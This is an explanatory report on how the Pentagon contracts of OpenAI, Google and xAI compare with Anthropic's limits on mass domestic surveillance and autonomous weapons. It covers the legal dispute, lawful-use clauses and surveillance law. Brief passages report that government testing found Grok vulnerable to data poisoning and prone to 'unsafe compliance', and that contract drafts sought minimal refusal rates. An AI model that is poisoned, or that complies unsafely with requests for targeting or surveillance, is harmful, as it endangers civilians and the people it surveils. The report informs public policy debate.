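# The military-use terms of OpenAI, Google and xAI compared with Anthropic's limits

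## The companies, the 2025 contracts and Anthropic's two limits

Military-use terms are the conditions on which an AI company lets armed forces use its models. Some are written into contracts and usage policies, and others are built into software that blocks or records certain requests. In the United States, these terms became the subject of a public dispute in early 2026. The Department of Defense, or Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted its AI suppliers to permit every lawful use of their models. Anthropic, which makes the model Claude, refused to drop its two limits, which ban mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon responded by designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which is a formal finding that a supplier endangers national security. Three competitors, xAI, OpenAI and Google, signed agreements for classified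 work that permit lawful use in general. Their agreements differ in the limits they add and in how much control the company keeps.

In this debate, a red line is a use of its model that a company says it will not allow. If every leading company kept the same red lines, the industry would have a common minimum standard that the government could not avoid by changing supplier. The main reason to read the three rival agreements closely is to see whether they weakened such a standard. This is difficult because the public has seen only parts of the contracts and has to rely on the companies' own descriptions for much of the rest.

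### The July 2025 contracts

All four companies build large language models, which are programs that learn patterns from large amounts of text. These models can answer questions, write code and, with access to other software, carry out tasks on their own. Anthropic, led by chief executive Dario Amodei, makes Claude. OpenAI, led by Sam Altman, makes ChatGPT. Google makes Gemini, and xAI, founded by Elon Musk, makes Grok.

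The Pentagon announced contracts with all four companies on 14 July 2025. Its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) gave each award a ceiling of $200 million. The contracts were to develop "agentic AI workflows" (CDAO, 2025), in which a model works through a chain of steps with little direction from a person. The office named warfighting, intelligence and business systems as areas of use, and mentioned no limit on what the military could do with the models.

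Fuller terms became public only in September 2026, after a lawsuit under the Freedom of Information Act. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* draws on more than 400 pages of contract papers, many heavily redacted, covering the original deals and later amendments. Each company agreed to build prototypes of AI tools that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". Those prototypes became the basis for the tools now running on the Pentagon's classified networks.

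All four contracts provide for the Pentagon and the companies to share information with each other. The Pentagon may give the companies test datasets for military uses, briefings on missions and threats, and its plans for adopting AI. The companies comment on the Pentagon's AI strategy and brief it on how their models perform and how they expect the technology to develop. Google also agreed to brief officials on the AI methods of US adversaries and to lead seminars on "responsible AI". Engineers and policy experts from all four firms join the Pentagon in tabletop exercises, which simulate real situations as a game.

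The companies must also provide the Pentagon with "risk forecasting", predictions of the dangers their own future models might pose. This requirement rests on the premise that the builders of a model know best what is coming next. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objected to the requirement in an interview with The Intercept because she sees a conflict of interest. In her view, AI companies' forecasts so far have offered little evidence and favored risks that suit the companies, such as an arms race with foreign rivals.

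All four contracts, including Anthropic's, mention refining models for "intelligence analysis, cybersecurity, and autonomous systems". Sophia Goodfriend, a University of Cambridge research fellow who studies machine learning in military conflict, sees this as a reason to doubt the red lines that Anthropic and OpenAI have since proclaimed. The phrase alone is weak evidence for that, because an autonomous system may be a supply drone or a program that defends a network, while Anthropic objects to weapons that choose and attack targets with no human involved. Still, Anthropic did agree to work that comes fairly close to the limit it later defended.

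The papers have large gaps. The Pentagon added items to its purchase as the project grew, and the government blacked out their descriptions. The set includes only one contract for classified work, OpenAI's of 27 February 2026, and The Intercept was still waiting for the equivalents from the other companies. Two further documents contain a request that OpenAI minimize its model's refusals, though OpenAI and the Pentagon call them drafts that the government released by mistake.

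### Claude on the classified networks

The four companies were equal on paper in July 2025, but Anthropic was well ahead in practice. Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) dates its support for American forces to June 2024 and describes it as the first frontier AI company, meaning a maker of the most capable models, on the government's classified networks. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the ruling in Anthropic's suit over its designation, gives the fullest account of the relationship. According to the undisputed facts in the order, the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, since March 2025. The Pentagon's counterintelligence agency cleared Anthropic for Top Secret work after 18 months of vetting, when the company's two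 restrictions already applied.

Claude reached the military's classified systems through Palantir, a data-analysis contractor. Until late February 2026 it was the only model available there, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026). The military uses these systems for its most sensitive intelligence work, weapons development and battlefield operations. ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok ran on unclassified systems, and their makers had already lifted their ordinary safeguards for that work, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma*. One of Axios' sources thought that permission for all lawful uses hardly mattered on unclassified systems, where staff mostly wanted help with things like slides. On classified systems the same permission covers targeting and intelligence, and defense officials admitted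 that replacing Claude there would be very difficult.

*Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) lists intelligence analysis, modeling and simulation, operational planning and cyber operations among the tasks Claude performed. Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon was looser than its policy for commercial customers and allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some kinds of intelligence collection. The military used Claude in the raid that captured Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro. The Intercept cites a Wall Street Journal report that US Central Command also used it in the bombing of Iran in March 2026, including to identify targets. So Anthropic's restrictions did not keep Claude out of lethal operations, and Anthropic did not intend them to.

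### The two limits and the reasons for them

Amodei's statement of 26 February 2026 is the clearest account of what Anthropic wanted. He wrote that "using these systems for mass domestic surveillance is incompatible with democratic values", but he supported lawful foreign intelligence and counterintelligence. His argument depends on a gap in the law that lets the government buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Any single record may reveal little, but a capable model can automatically combine them into a picture of a person's whole life, and can do this for a very large number of people. If he is right, a promise to stay within the law does not rule out the practice he objected to, because the law permits it.

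Anthropic also had a practical worry that Claude might end up "collecting more information about U.S. persons than the user intended". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California took that phrase from the company's evidence.

Amodei defined fully autonomous weapons as those that pick and attack their targets with humans "out of the loop entirely". He called partially autonomous weapons, like those used in Ukraine, vital to the defense of democracy, and thought fully autonomous ones might prove critical too. But he objected that "frontier AI systems are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons", so using them would put troops and civilians at risk. He added that such weapons need oversight and guardrails that do not yet exist. Anthropic offered to work with the Pentagon on research to make the systems more reliable, but by Amodei's account the Pentagon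 did not accept.

The two limits therefore have different justifications. Better models would weaken the case against autonomous weapons but, if anything, strengthen the case against mass surveillance, which Anthropic called "a violation of fundamental rights". Neither February statement defines how much surveillance counts as "mass", and the company's wording for the weapons limit varies between "fully autonomous weapons" and "lethal autonomous warfare".

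The Pentagon's reply was mostly about who decides how the military uses Anthropic's models. At a meeting on 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Amodei that the concerns were "understandable", but that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. Officials had already told Axios that the military could not be expected to argue with a supplier over individual uses, before or after the fact. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, later said that at a negotiating session on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon it would have to call the company in real time for an exception to a red line.

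The Pentagon's best point is that a ban with exceptions granted by telephone gives the company a say in the middle of an operation. A flat ban on two uses only limits the product, much like a manufacturer's warning. Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, rejected that reading and described the exceptions as "high-level usage areas, and not operational decision-making". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence that Anthropic had sought to restrict operations beyond its usage policies. It also found that Anthropic could neither see the Pentagon's requests to Claude nor shut the model down, so the limits existed only as contract terms.

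### From the demand to the new agreements

The dispute began in fall 2025, during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and accept a lawful-use clause, which would let the government use the model for any purpose the law permits. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. From 4 December, Amodei and Michael exchanged draft contract language by email. On 9 January 2026, Hegseth ordered the department to put an "any lawful use" provision into every contract for AI services. On 23 February, Axios reported that xAI had accepted the standard and signed an agreement for classified systems. The next day, Hegseth gave Amodei until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the standard too. If Anthropic refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or obtain Claude without the restrictions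 under the Defense Production Act, which allows the government to compel companies to supply it. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, remarking that the first threat implied the company was a danger and the second implied its product was essential.

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline passed, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and other agencies that relied on it. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation. According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), OpenAI reached its own classified agreement that same day and asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. Anthropic received the letter on 4 March, and that morning Michael was still emailing Amodei about contract language: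 "I think we are very close here." Google's agreement followed on 27 April. On 1 May the Pentagon announced classified-network agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, and Breaking Defense (2026) reported that Oracle joined the list later that day. The list does not include Anthropic, and it has SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, in place of xAI, which SpaceX had acquired in February.

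Hegseth designated Anthropic under two different laws, and the company has since won in one court and lost in another. On 27 August 2026 Judge Rita Lin in California struck down one designation and Trump's government-wide ban as unlawful retaliation for the company's criticism of the government. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that the majority thought it reasonable to worry that an overly constrained model might shut down during a military operation. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law concerns suppliers who might sabotage or manipulate a product, not a contractor that openly enforces its own terms. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, reported that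 Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. By then the Pentagon had moved most of its classified AI work off Anthropic's models. The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, judged that the full court would probably take it up.

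## The permission for all lawful uses

Hegseth's January order on lawful-use language appeared in an AI strategy memorandum from the Department of War (2026), which allowed 180 days, until early July, to carry it out. The same passage directs the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Hegseth also wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment is how well a model's behavior matches what people intend. xAI, OpenAI and Google had all accepted the principle of allowing all lawful uses by the end of April, before the deadline.

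### How the clause works

Vendors often restrict what the government does with their products. When an agency buys commercial software, the vendor's acceptable-use policy is the starting point, and the agency has to negotiate for wider rights, as the procurement scholar Jessica Tillipman explained in Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026). The Pentagon made the July 2025 awards as "other transactions", which fall outside the ordinary federal purchasing rules, so their terms were whatever the two sides negotiated. Under a lawful-use clause, the government starts with permission to use the model for anything that isn't forbidden by law or by another term of the contract.

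This permission is wide because few laws deal with AI. *All Lawful Use*, an anonymous guest post on Astral Codex Ten written with help from an expert in national security law, agrees with Amodei about the data that the government buys, and finds that an agency may generally analyze as much of it as it likes. The post identifies no statute specifically about autonomous weapons. The main rule on those weapons is DoD Directive 3000.09, a policy that the Pentagon promises to follow but wrote itself and can change without Congress.

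The government also decides, at least at first, whether a use is lawful. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) calls it "the first and often only interpreter in the moment". A company that disagrees can raise a dispute, but any ruling would come months or years after the military had acted. The government has read the law very broadly before. Astral Codex Ten gives an example from the War on Terror, when the Office of Legal Counsel in President George W. Bush's Justice Department issued an opinion that he could order the bulk collection of phone and internet records, without a warrant, on his own inherent authority. Many Justice Department officials threatened to resign, and Congress eventually ended the program. But while the opinion stood, the executive branch treated the collection as lawful, so a lawful-use clause would not have prevented it from using a company's model for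 that purpose.

Anthropic wanted exceptions to lawful use, which would bar certain uses even where they are legal, whereas a term that restates the law bars only what is already illegal. For example, an agency might buy the phone locations of a million Americans and ask a model to work out who attended a series of protests. An exception for mass domestic surveillance would forbid the request, but a promise to comply with the Fourth Amendment, which restricts government searches, would forbid it only if the Constitution already did. The agency's own lawyers would be the first to judge whether it did.

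Restating the law in a contract still has some value. OpenAI could not normally sue over violations of other people's Fourth Amendment rights, but Tillipman wrote in Washington Technology that the company could treat such a violation as a breach of its own contract. A restatement could also do more if it held the parties to the law as it stood on the day of signing, which OpenAI says its contract does.

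The clause may also affect what a company can build into its software. In *A Tale of Three Contracts*, the blogger thezvi (2026), drawing partly on private sources, writes that both sides fought so hard over the wording because they believed an all-lawful-use clause would limit the safety stack, the layers that restrict what a deployed model does. Under such a clause, they thought, a company could not legally design those layers to refuse lawful requests. Thezvi does not vouch for this theory. If the theory is right, an exception forbids a use and also entitles the company to block it. A company without that exception would break its contract by blocking the same request. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for civilian agencies, has drafted a clause that would settle the matter in the government's favor. According to Tillipman, it would prohibit AI systems from refusing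 work on the basis of a contractor's "discretionary policies".

### OpenAI's and Google's wording

Of the three rivals, only OpenAI has published any of its contract. The excerpt it released on 28 February allows the Pentagon to use the system "for all lawful purposes", provided that the use is "consistent with applicable law, operational requirements, and well-established safety and oversight protocols". The reference to applicable law adds nothing to the word "lawful". The operational requirements are presumably the military's own. The protocols could be a real limit if they include OpenAI's procedures, but the excerpt does not specify whose protocols they are.

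Most of the other published sentences also depend on existing law. The weapons sentence applies only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Tillipman concluded in Washington Technology that the excerpt does not give OpenAI the kind of free-standing right to prohibit lawful uses that Anthropic wanted. The wording on purchased personal data that OpenAI added on 2 March may be an exception, because on a plain reading it prohibits something current law allows. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) is harsher, saying the deal "ultimately allows for any uses the government deems legal". That describes the permission sentence fairly but does not account for the March addition or OpenAI's control of its software.

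This is the best evidence for any of the three agreements, though OpenAI chose which sentences to publish. The contract papers The Intercept obtained through its lawsuit add little. The document dated 27 February confirms that OpenAI will place engineers with the military, including at combatant commands (the headquarters that run operations). It also has a section on "System Oversight", but the government blacked out all of it.

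Official confirmation of a document has proved unreliable. A Justice Department lawyer told The Intercept that a paper calling for "minimal refusal rates" was the signed version of an OpenAI contract. Hours later, after the reporters had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told them to disregard that answer. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the papers it received is marked as a draft.

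Google's permission reportedly covers "any lawful government purpose". The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon* (2026) attributes that phrase to the technology news site The Information, which relied on one anonymous source. The broader claim that the agreement allows lawful uses has better support. Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026) reports that a Pentagon official confirmed to the newspaper that the agreement includes "lawful use" language. It also reports that Google has no veto over lawful operational decisions. In Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026), Google confirmed that it had amended its Pentagon contract to provide access through an API, a connection that lets other software send requests to a model.

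The word "government" might make Google's permission wider than OpenAI's, which names only the Department of War as the user. But no one outside the deal has seen the surrounding sentences, which may narrow the permission. Google told the Washington Examiner that it remained committed to a "consensus" against using AI for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. It did not say in that statement that its contract forbids either use.

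### xAI's agreement

xAI seems to have accepted the Pentagon's standard before its competitors did. While the other companies were still negotiating, a senior administration official told Axios that one of them was already "ok with 'all lawful use' at any classification level". Another source identified that company as xAI. It was also the only leading AI company to bid in its own right in the Pentagon's contest for autonomous drone software, where OpenAI had only a limited role translating voice commands. A defense official confirmed the February signing to Axios.

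The evidence for xAI's terms is the weakest of the three. xAI did not respond to Axios' requests for comment, and the officials who described the deal had a reason to publicize it. One of them acknowledged to Axios that the fight with Anthropic was a useful way to set the tone for talks with its rivals. The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot* (2026) also stated that xAI had agreed to the lawful-use language, but the text of the agreement has not been made public. In a letter of 15 March, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) asked Hegseth to provide a copy by 30 March.

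None of these reports identifies a red line that xAI published or requested. The Next Web wrote that the company had signed "without apparent restrictions". Tillipman quotes Altman telling OpenAI staff that at least one competitor, which he assumed would be xAI, would offer to "do whatever you want". Altman was describing a rival, however, and xAI's secret contract may well restate existing law, as OpenAI's does. The Commercial Dispatch reported in May that one company's agreement calls for human oversight of autonomous missions and respect for civil liberties, but the source did not name the company. The xAI papers that The Intercept has received contain no section on oversight, which proves little because they do not include the classified agreement.

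Well before the agreement, Hegseth announced in a speech at SpaceX on 12 January that Grok would join Google's model on the Pentagon's network, according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon is embracing Musk's Grok AI chatbot as it draws global outcry* (2026). Days earlier, Grok had caused an international outcry by producing sexualized fake images of people without their consent.

Other officials had doubted Grok for years. According to The Wall Street Journal, the Pentagon's AI office under President Biden declined to use it, partly because its training data was hard to trace and xAI had done too little red teaming (attacking its own system to find weaknesses). In November 2024, a classified review by the National Security Agency found security concerns with Grok that it did not find with Claude and other models. More recent government testing suggested that Grok was unusually vulnerable to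 data poisoning, in which someone corrupts a model's underlying data with false or biased material. The team of Matthew Johnson, the Pentagon's chief of responsible AI, had circulated memos about Grok's problems. Johnson resigned in February 2026, partly because he thought safety had become an afterthought. Officials did find Grok good at imitating an adversary, which is useful in war games.

The Journal quotes a GSA report that found in Grok "a broader tendency toward unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations". This finding bears most directly on the lawful-use clause, because if a model rarely refuses and its maker has asked for no exceptions, the main restraints left are the law and the user's judgment. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell answered the Journal's questions by calling xAI a "national champion" and saying that the department looked forward to deploying Grok.

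Reports since then conflict on how much the government uses Grok. In May, Reuters' *Exclusive-Grok falls flat in Washington, undercutting SpaceX's AI growth story* (2026) called the chatbot a flop with the US government, drawing on input from seven federal employees and three contracting experts. In June, the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said under oath that Grok was in use in Project Maven, the military's AI-assisted targeting program. He also said that Maven had enabled American forces to hit 2,000 targets in Iran within 96 hours, according to Space War's *Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran*.

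That sworn statement is good evidence that Grok now does classified work, but weaker evidence that it helped with those strikes. Claude originally powered Maven, and thezvi wrote in early March, during the Iran conflict, that xAI's model was not yet ready for classified networks. Stanley was also supporting xAI in a lawsuit over the gas turbines at one of its data centers, so the government had an interest in showing how much the military needed Grok.

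The merger with SpaceX makes the terms even harder to follow, because it is not publicly known whether SpaceX's own agreement in May replaced xAI's or added to it. SpaceX also had money at stake. Reuters reported that interest in its planned stock offering came partly from its promise to win a large share of the AI market.

### Who should set the limits

Emil Michael made the Pentagon's case to reporters in February, as reported in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO says it's 'not democratic' for Anthropic to limit military use* (2026). He argued that Congress passes laws, the president signs them, agencies write regulations and everyone complies. In his view, a company that adds its own rules "above and beyond what Congress has passed" makes a decision that belongs to elected government. Michael did want guardrails, but he told DefenseScoop that they should fit the military's uses "so long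 as they're lawful". He also objected on practical grounds, telling Pirate Wires that he had gone through scenario after scenario with Anthropic and protested that he could not "know every exception for a three-million-person department".

The practical objection has some force. Michael's example was a drone swarm approaching a base faster than people can react, and a badly written ban on autonomous weapons might rule out the only workable defense. But this mainly supports drafting exceptions carefully, and it applies less to surveillance of Americans, where a few seconds rarely matter.

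Michael is right that nobody elected Anthropic. But the company's limits applied only to its own product, and Amodei accepted that the Pentagon could choose a different supplier. Michael's democratic argument would be stronger against limits shared by every leading company, because the government could then get no leading model without them. His appeal to Congress also has a weakness, because the Pentagon, not Congress, wrote the lawful-use requirement and Directive 3000.09.

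Michael told CBS News in *Pentagon official on Anthropic AI feud* that law and Pentagon policy already barred both uses Anthropic feared, and that the department had offered to acknowledge those rules in writing. If so, it is hard to see what harm two explicit exceptions would have done. He said the military had to prepare for what China was doing and would never promise a company in writing not to defend itself. That is a reason to keep options open on weapons, but hardly on surveillance of Americans. According to thezvi, the Pentagon insisted in the final talks on being able to analyze large amounts of commercial and public data about Americans. This would explain its position, but the post does not name its sources for the claim.

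Anthropic replied that legality is too weak a test. Amodei wrote that to the extent that mass surveillance is legal, it is only because "the law has not yet caught up" with AI. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, made the same point about purchased data to Fortune (2026). Astral Codex Ten adds that cost used to be the strongest restraint, because no agency had enough staff to read everyone's messages, but AI largely removes that restraint.

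Still, a gap in the law does not mean that Anthropic should fill it. Amodei noted that purchases of Americans' data had provoked opposition from both parties in Congress, but Michael could answer that Congress knew about the practice and left it legal. Anthropic's stronger claim is that a company may decline to take part in something legal that it thinks is wrong. Declining requires no authority over anyone else. On weapons, Anthropic also has relevant expertise, since a model's maker is well placed to know how often the model fails, but that expertise gives it no special standing on how much privacy Americans should have.

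The digital-rights group EFF criticized relying on "applicable laws" because governments sometimes adopt "extreme and unfounded interpretations" of them. It also argued that secret agreements and technical assurances cannot replace enforceable legal limits. This second criticism applies as much to Anthropic's approach as to OpenAI's, because a private contract binds only the parties that sign it, and they can change it whenever they both agree.

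Heidy Khlaaf also objects to companies' influence, but for different reasons from Michael's. She told The Intercept that private corporations now make decisions in warfare that are "ultimately state obligations", meaning both the targets a model recommends and the guardrails on a military's use of it. Her objection therefore applies to OpenAI's safety stack as well as Anthropic's exceptions. It does not support removing safeguards, since she also worried that a model with minimal refusals would have few or none. In her other interview with The Intercept, she called for independent assessment instead of companies forecasting the risks of their own models.

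Khlaaf is right that a state cannot hand its duties in war to a supplier. But a lawful-use clause does not remove companies from military decisions, because whoever trains a model influences which targets it recommends and which requests it refuses, whatever the contract permits. Independent assessment would at least let someone other than the seller and the customer examine those choices.

The table sets out the permission each company accepted, or in Anthropic's case sought, with the source for it.

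| Company | Permission | Source | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "all lawful purposes", consistent with applicable law, operational requirements and safety and oversight protocols | Excerpt published by OpenAI | Strong for the published sentences; the full text is secret |
| Google | "any lawful government purpose" | One anonymous source in The Information, as relayed by The Next Web; a Pentagon official confirmed "lawful use" language to the Washington Examiner | Good for the principle, moderate for the exact words |
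| xAI | "all lawful use", reportedly at any classification level | Unnamed officials and another source quoted by Axios; a defense official confirmed the signing to Axios | Fair for the principle; no contract text or company comment |
| Anthropic | Lawful use with two exceptions, which the Pentagon rejected | Public statement by Amodei | Strong for the company's position; the draft contracts are not public |

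## The limits on domestic surveillance

Anthropic wanted its own contractual ban on mass domestic surveillance because it thought the law allowed too much. OpenAI at first relied mainly on the law, then added stronger wording within days. The practical difference between these approaches depends on what the law already forbids.

### What the law forbids and permits

Under the Fourth Amendment, the government usually needs a judge's warrant to carry out a search. But since the 1970s, courts have generally held that people lose this protection for records that a company holds about them, a rule known as the third-party doctrine. The Supreme Court has narrowed that rule for phone data. In *Carpenter* (2018), it decided that police need a warrant to track someone's phone for a week or more. On 29 June 2026, it extended this protection to shorter periods in *Chatrie v. United States*. In that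 case, police investigating a credit-union robbery in Virginia had obtained Google's location records for phones near the scene.

Neither ruling dealt with data that the government buys, and the Pentagon has bought such data for years. According to The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026), the Defense Intelligence Agency tracked Americans' movements without a warrant by buying access to their GPS coordinates, and its lawyers approved. US Special Operations Command bought location records from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. Jake Laperruque, a surveillance specialist at the Center for Democracy & Technology, points out that if only 1% of those users were American, the command acquired data on nearly a million Americans. His *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense* (2026) is the most detailed legal criticism of OpenAI's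 surveillance terms.

Intelligence officials do not read *Carpenter* as requiring a warrant for data they buy, according to the law review article *End-Running Warrants*. Tokson's *Government Purchases of Private Data* (2024) found that most government bodies had reached the same conclusion, though some thought the Fourth Amendment did regulate purchases. The executive branch has never published its reasoning, and Laperruque wrote in March that no independent court had ruled on the practice.

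*Chatrie* makes the government's position harder to defend. In *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling*, Laperruque and Ringrose (2026) argue that people whose apps quietly sell their locations have not chosen to share them in any ordinary sense, and that it should not matter whether the government paid. But they doubt the courts will settle the question soon. Agencies buy data in secret, so few people learn of a purchase they could challenge. The immigration agency ICE also has another argument, that data tied to a phone's advertising ID instead of its number raises no constitutional problem, even though analysts can often work out whose phone it is.

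The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) mostly concerns communications. Its most disputed part, Section 702, let agencies target foreigners outside the United States without a separate court order for each target. Some of those foreigners talk to Americans, so the agencies collect the Americans' messages too. The agencies call this "incidental" collection because the Americans were not the target, even though the collection may be expected. Officials can then search the stored messages for a particular American. The government maintains that such a search is not "surveillance", which in its view ends once it has collected the data.

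Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026). Before it lapsed, the privacy group EPIC urged Congress to require a court order for searches about Americans and to stop agencies from avoiding the courts by buying data from brokers (*FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension*).

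Executive Order 12333 governs much of the intelligence collection that FISA does not, especially abroad. Laperruque names three programs under it that collected data on millions of people: CO-TRAVELER, Dishfire and SOMALGET. Agencies also rely on this order when they buy large commercial datasets. So an agency that would need a warrant to demand phone locations from Google believes it may buy similar records from a data broker.

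All these rules mainly govern how the government obtains information. They do much less to limit what it does with information it already has, which is why bulk analysis by AI matters so much to Anthropic's argument. If a model combined purchased records into profiles of Americans, as Amodei feared, the government would have collected nothing new, so no rule about collection would apply. Only a limit on use would prevent this. According to thezvi, Anthropic's earlier contract included one that expressly prohibited domestic mass surveillance.

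### OpenAI's wording of 28 February

The first version of OpenAI's surveillance clause has three sentences. The first requires "any handling of private information" for "intelligence activities" to comply with the Fourth Amendment, the National Security Act of 1947 (which organizes the intelligence agencies), FISA, Executive Order 12333 and certain Pentagon directives. This leaves a gap, because the military also handles personal data for other reasons, such as protecting its bases or preparing to deploy troops in an American city.

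The sentences OpenAI has published from the contract do not define "private information." SiliconANGLE (2026), citing Axios, reported that the phrase did not prevent the use of personal data from brokers. The government could argue that data anyone can buy is not private.

Several of the listed laws have coexisted with mass surveillance. For about a decade, the government collected Americans' phone records in bulk under Section 215, another provision of FISA. Executive Order 12333 is an even stranger safeguard, because it is the authority agencies use to buy data. *Is OpenAI's Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* (Glover, 2026) quotes Dave Kasten, head of policy at the AI safety group Palisade Research, as saying that "every bad intelligence scandal in the last 30 years had a legal memo" claiming compliance with these authorities.

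The sentence's last words, which refer to directives "requiring a defined foreign intelligence purpose", may be its most useful. An analyst who wanted to profile Americans out of curiosity or for a political reason would not have such a purpose. But many legitimate foreign-intelligence projects use datasets with information about many Americans. The Pentagon can also interpret and rewrite the directives, because they are its own.

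The second sentence forbids "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information". Under FISA, a U.S. person is roughly a citizen or permanent resident. The word "unconstrained" suggests that constrained monitoring is acceptable, and almost any official program has some constraint, even if only a supervisor's approval. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, called the wording "not a complete prohibition" and thought it preserved "optionality for leadership". EFF asked what "unconstrained" means and who decides.

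That sentence ends with "as consistent with these authorities", which is hard to parse. It could mean that the ban applies only as far as the listed laws require, in which case the sentence adds nothing to them. It could also mean that both sides agree that unconstrained monitoring would violate those laws. The second reading is better for OpenAI because it would stop the Pentagon from later arguing that such monitoring was legal. Even then, the ban would cover only unconstrained monitoring.

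The third sentence bars domestic law enforcement "except as permitted by the Posse Comitatus Act and other applicable law". That act restricts the use of troops as police. The exception covers everything the law permits, so this sentence also restates existing law.

OpenAI defended the clause in its published answers, writing that the Pentagon "considers mass domestic surveillance illegal" and that the contract makes explicit that lawful use does not include it. But the phrase "mass domestic surveillance" does not appear in the published contract language. The Pentagon regards buying Americans' data as lawful, so if it sincerely considers mass domestic surveillance illegal, it must mean something narrower by the term than Amodei did.

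Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, gave the second defense. She wrote that OpenAI had accepted the lawful-use language but required the Pentagon "to define the laws that constrained them" in the contract itself. This requirement is reasonable and helps if the government later tries to ignore one of those laws, but it does not restrict anything those laws allow. Mulligan also seems to have misjudged what they allow. Asked on X whether the contract would let the Pentagon obtain or analyze commercial data at scale, she replied, "The Pentagon has no legal authority to do this." The Intercept called this false and cited a declassified 2022 intelligence report that describes the Pentagon and other agencies collecting such data. Senator Ron Wyden, who has exposed several of these programs, told the outlet that the Pentagon had bought and analyzed "vast amounts" of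 Americans' data for years.

### The addition of 2 March

After a public backlash, OpenAI and the Pentagon added two sentences. OpenAI calls them additional language, so the February text presumably still applies. The first bars the Pentagon from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons or nationals. In the second, the Pentagon accepts that this prohibits "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of those people, including through "the procurement or use of commercially acquired personal or identifiable information".

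The new sentences are a considerable improvement. They apply beyond intelligence activities, and they replace the worst word in the February text, "unconstrained", with a ban on domestic surveillance itself. They also deal directly with commercially acquired data, Anthropic's greatest concern, and the word "use" extends their coverage to what happens after the data is bought. The addition is even broader than Anthropic's limit in one respect, because it omits the word "mass" and so should protect individual Americans as well as large groups.

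The critics object mainly to the words "intentionally" and "deliberate", which were not in the February text. Both EFF and Laperruque connected them to incidental collection. An agency that buys a worldwide set of phone locations to look for foreigners knows that the set will include Americans, but it can say it did not intend to monitor them. A former Pentagon official who had worked on military AI told The Intercept that the word was "the get out of jail free card right there". The Intercept also recalled a Senate hearing in March 2013, when Wyden asked James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected any data on millions of Americans. Clapper said no, then added, "Not wittingly." Documents that Edward Snowden leaked a few months later showed that the NSA routinely collected such data.

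Some qualification was probably unavoidable, because the Pentagon would almost immediately have broken, by accident, a promise that no American's name would ever pass through a model. But the parties could have dealt with accidents more narrowly, for example by requiring analysts to remove or mask any Americans' records they come across. As written, the clause does not cover the situation Anthropic had described to the court, in which a model gathers more about Americans than its user intended.

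The contract also apparently does not define "tracking", "surveillance" or "monitoring". If "surveillance" has the government's usual meaning, it covers only collecting data, not analyzing data that an agency already owns. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, doubted that the Pentagon would count it as surveillance to compile dossiers on private citizens from federal and commercial databases. Carson is not a neutral critic, because he co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds, but his point matches the government's long-standing position on FISA. Laperruque's examples of work that might fall into this gap include analyzing travel patterns across the stretches of border that the government has designated as "National Defense Areas" and profiling visitors to certain websites.

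This objection is weaker than the one about intention. The sentence also covers "tracking" and "monitoring", which the surveillance laws generally do not define, so a court might well give those words their ordinary meaning. A ban on surveillance through the "use" of purchased data would also make little sense if surveillance always ended at the purchase.

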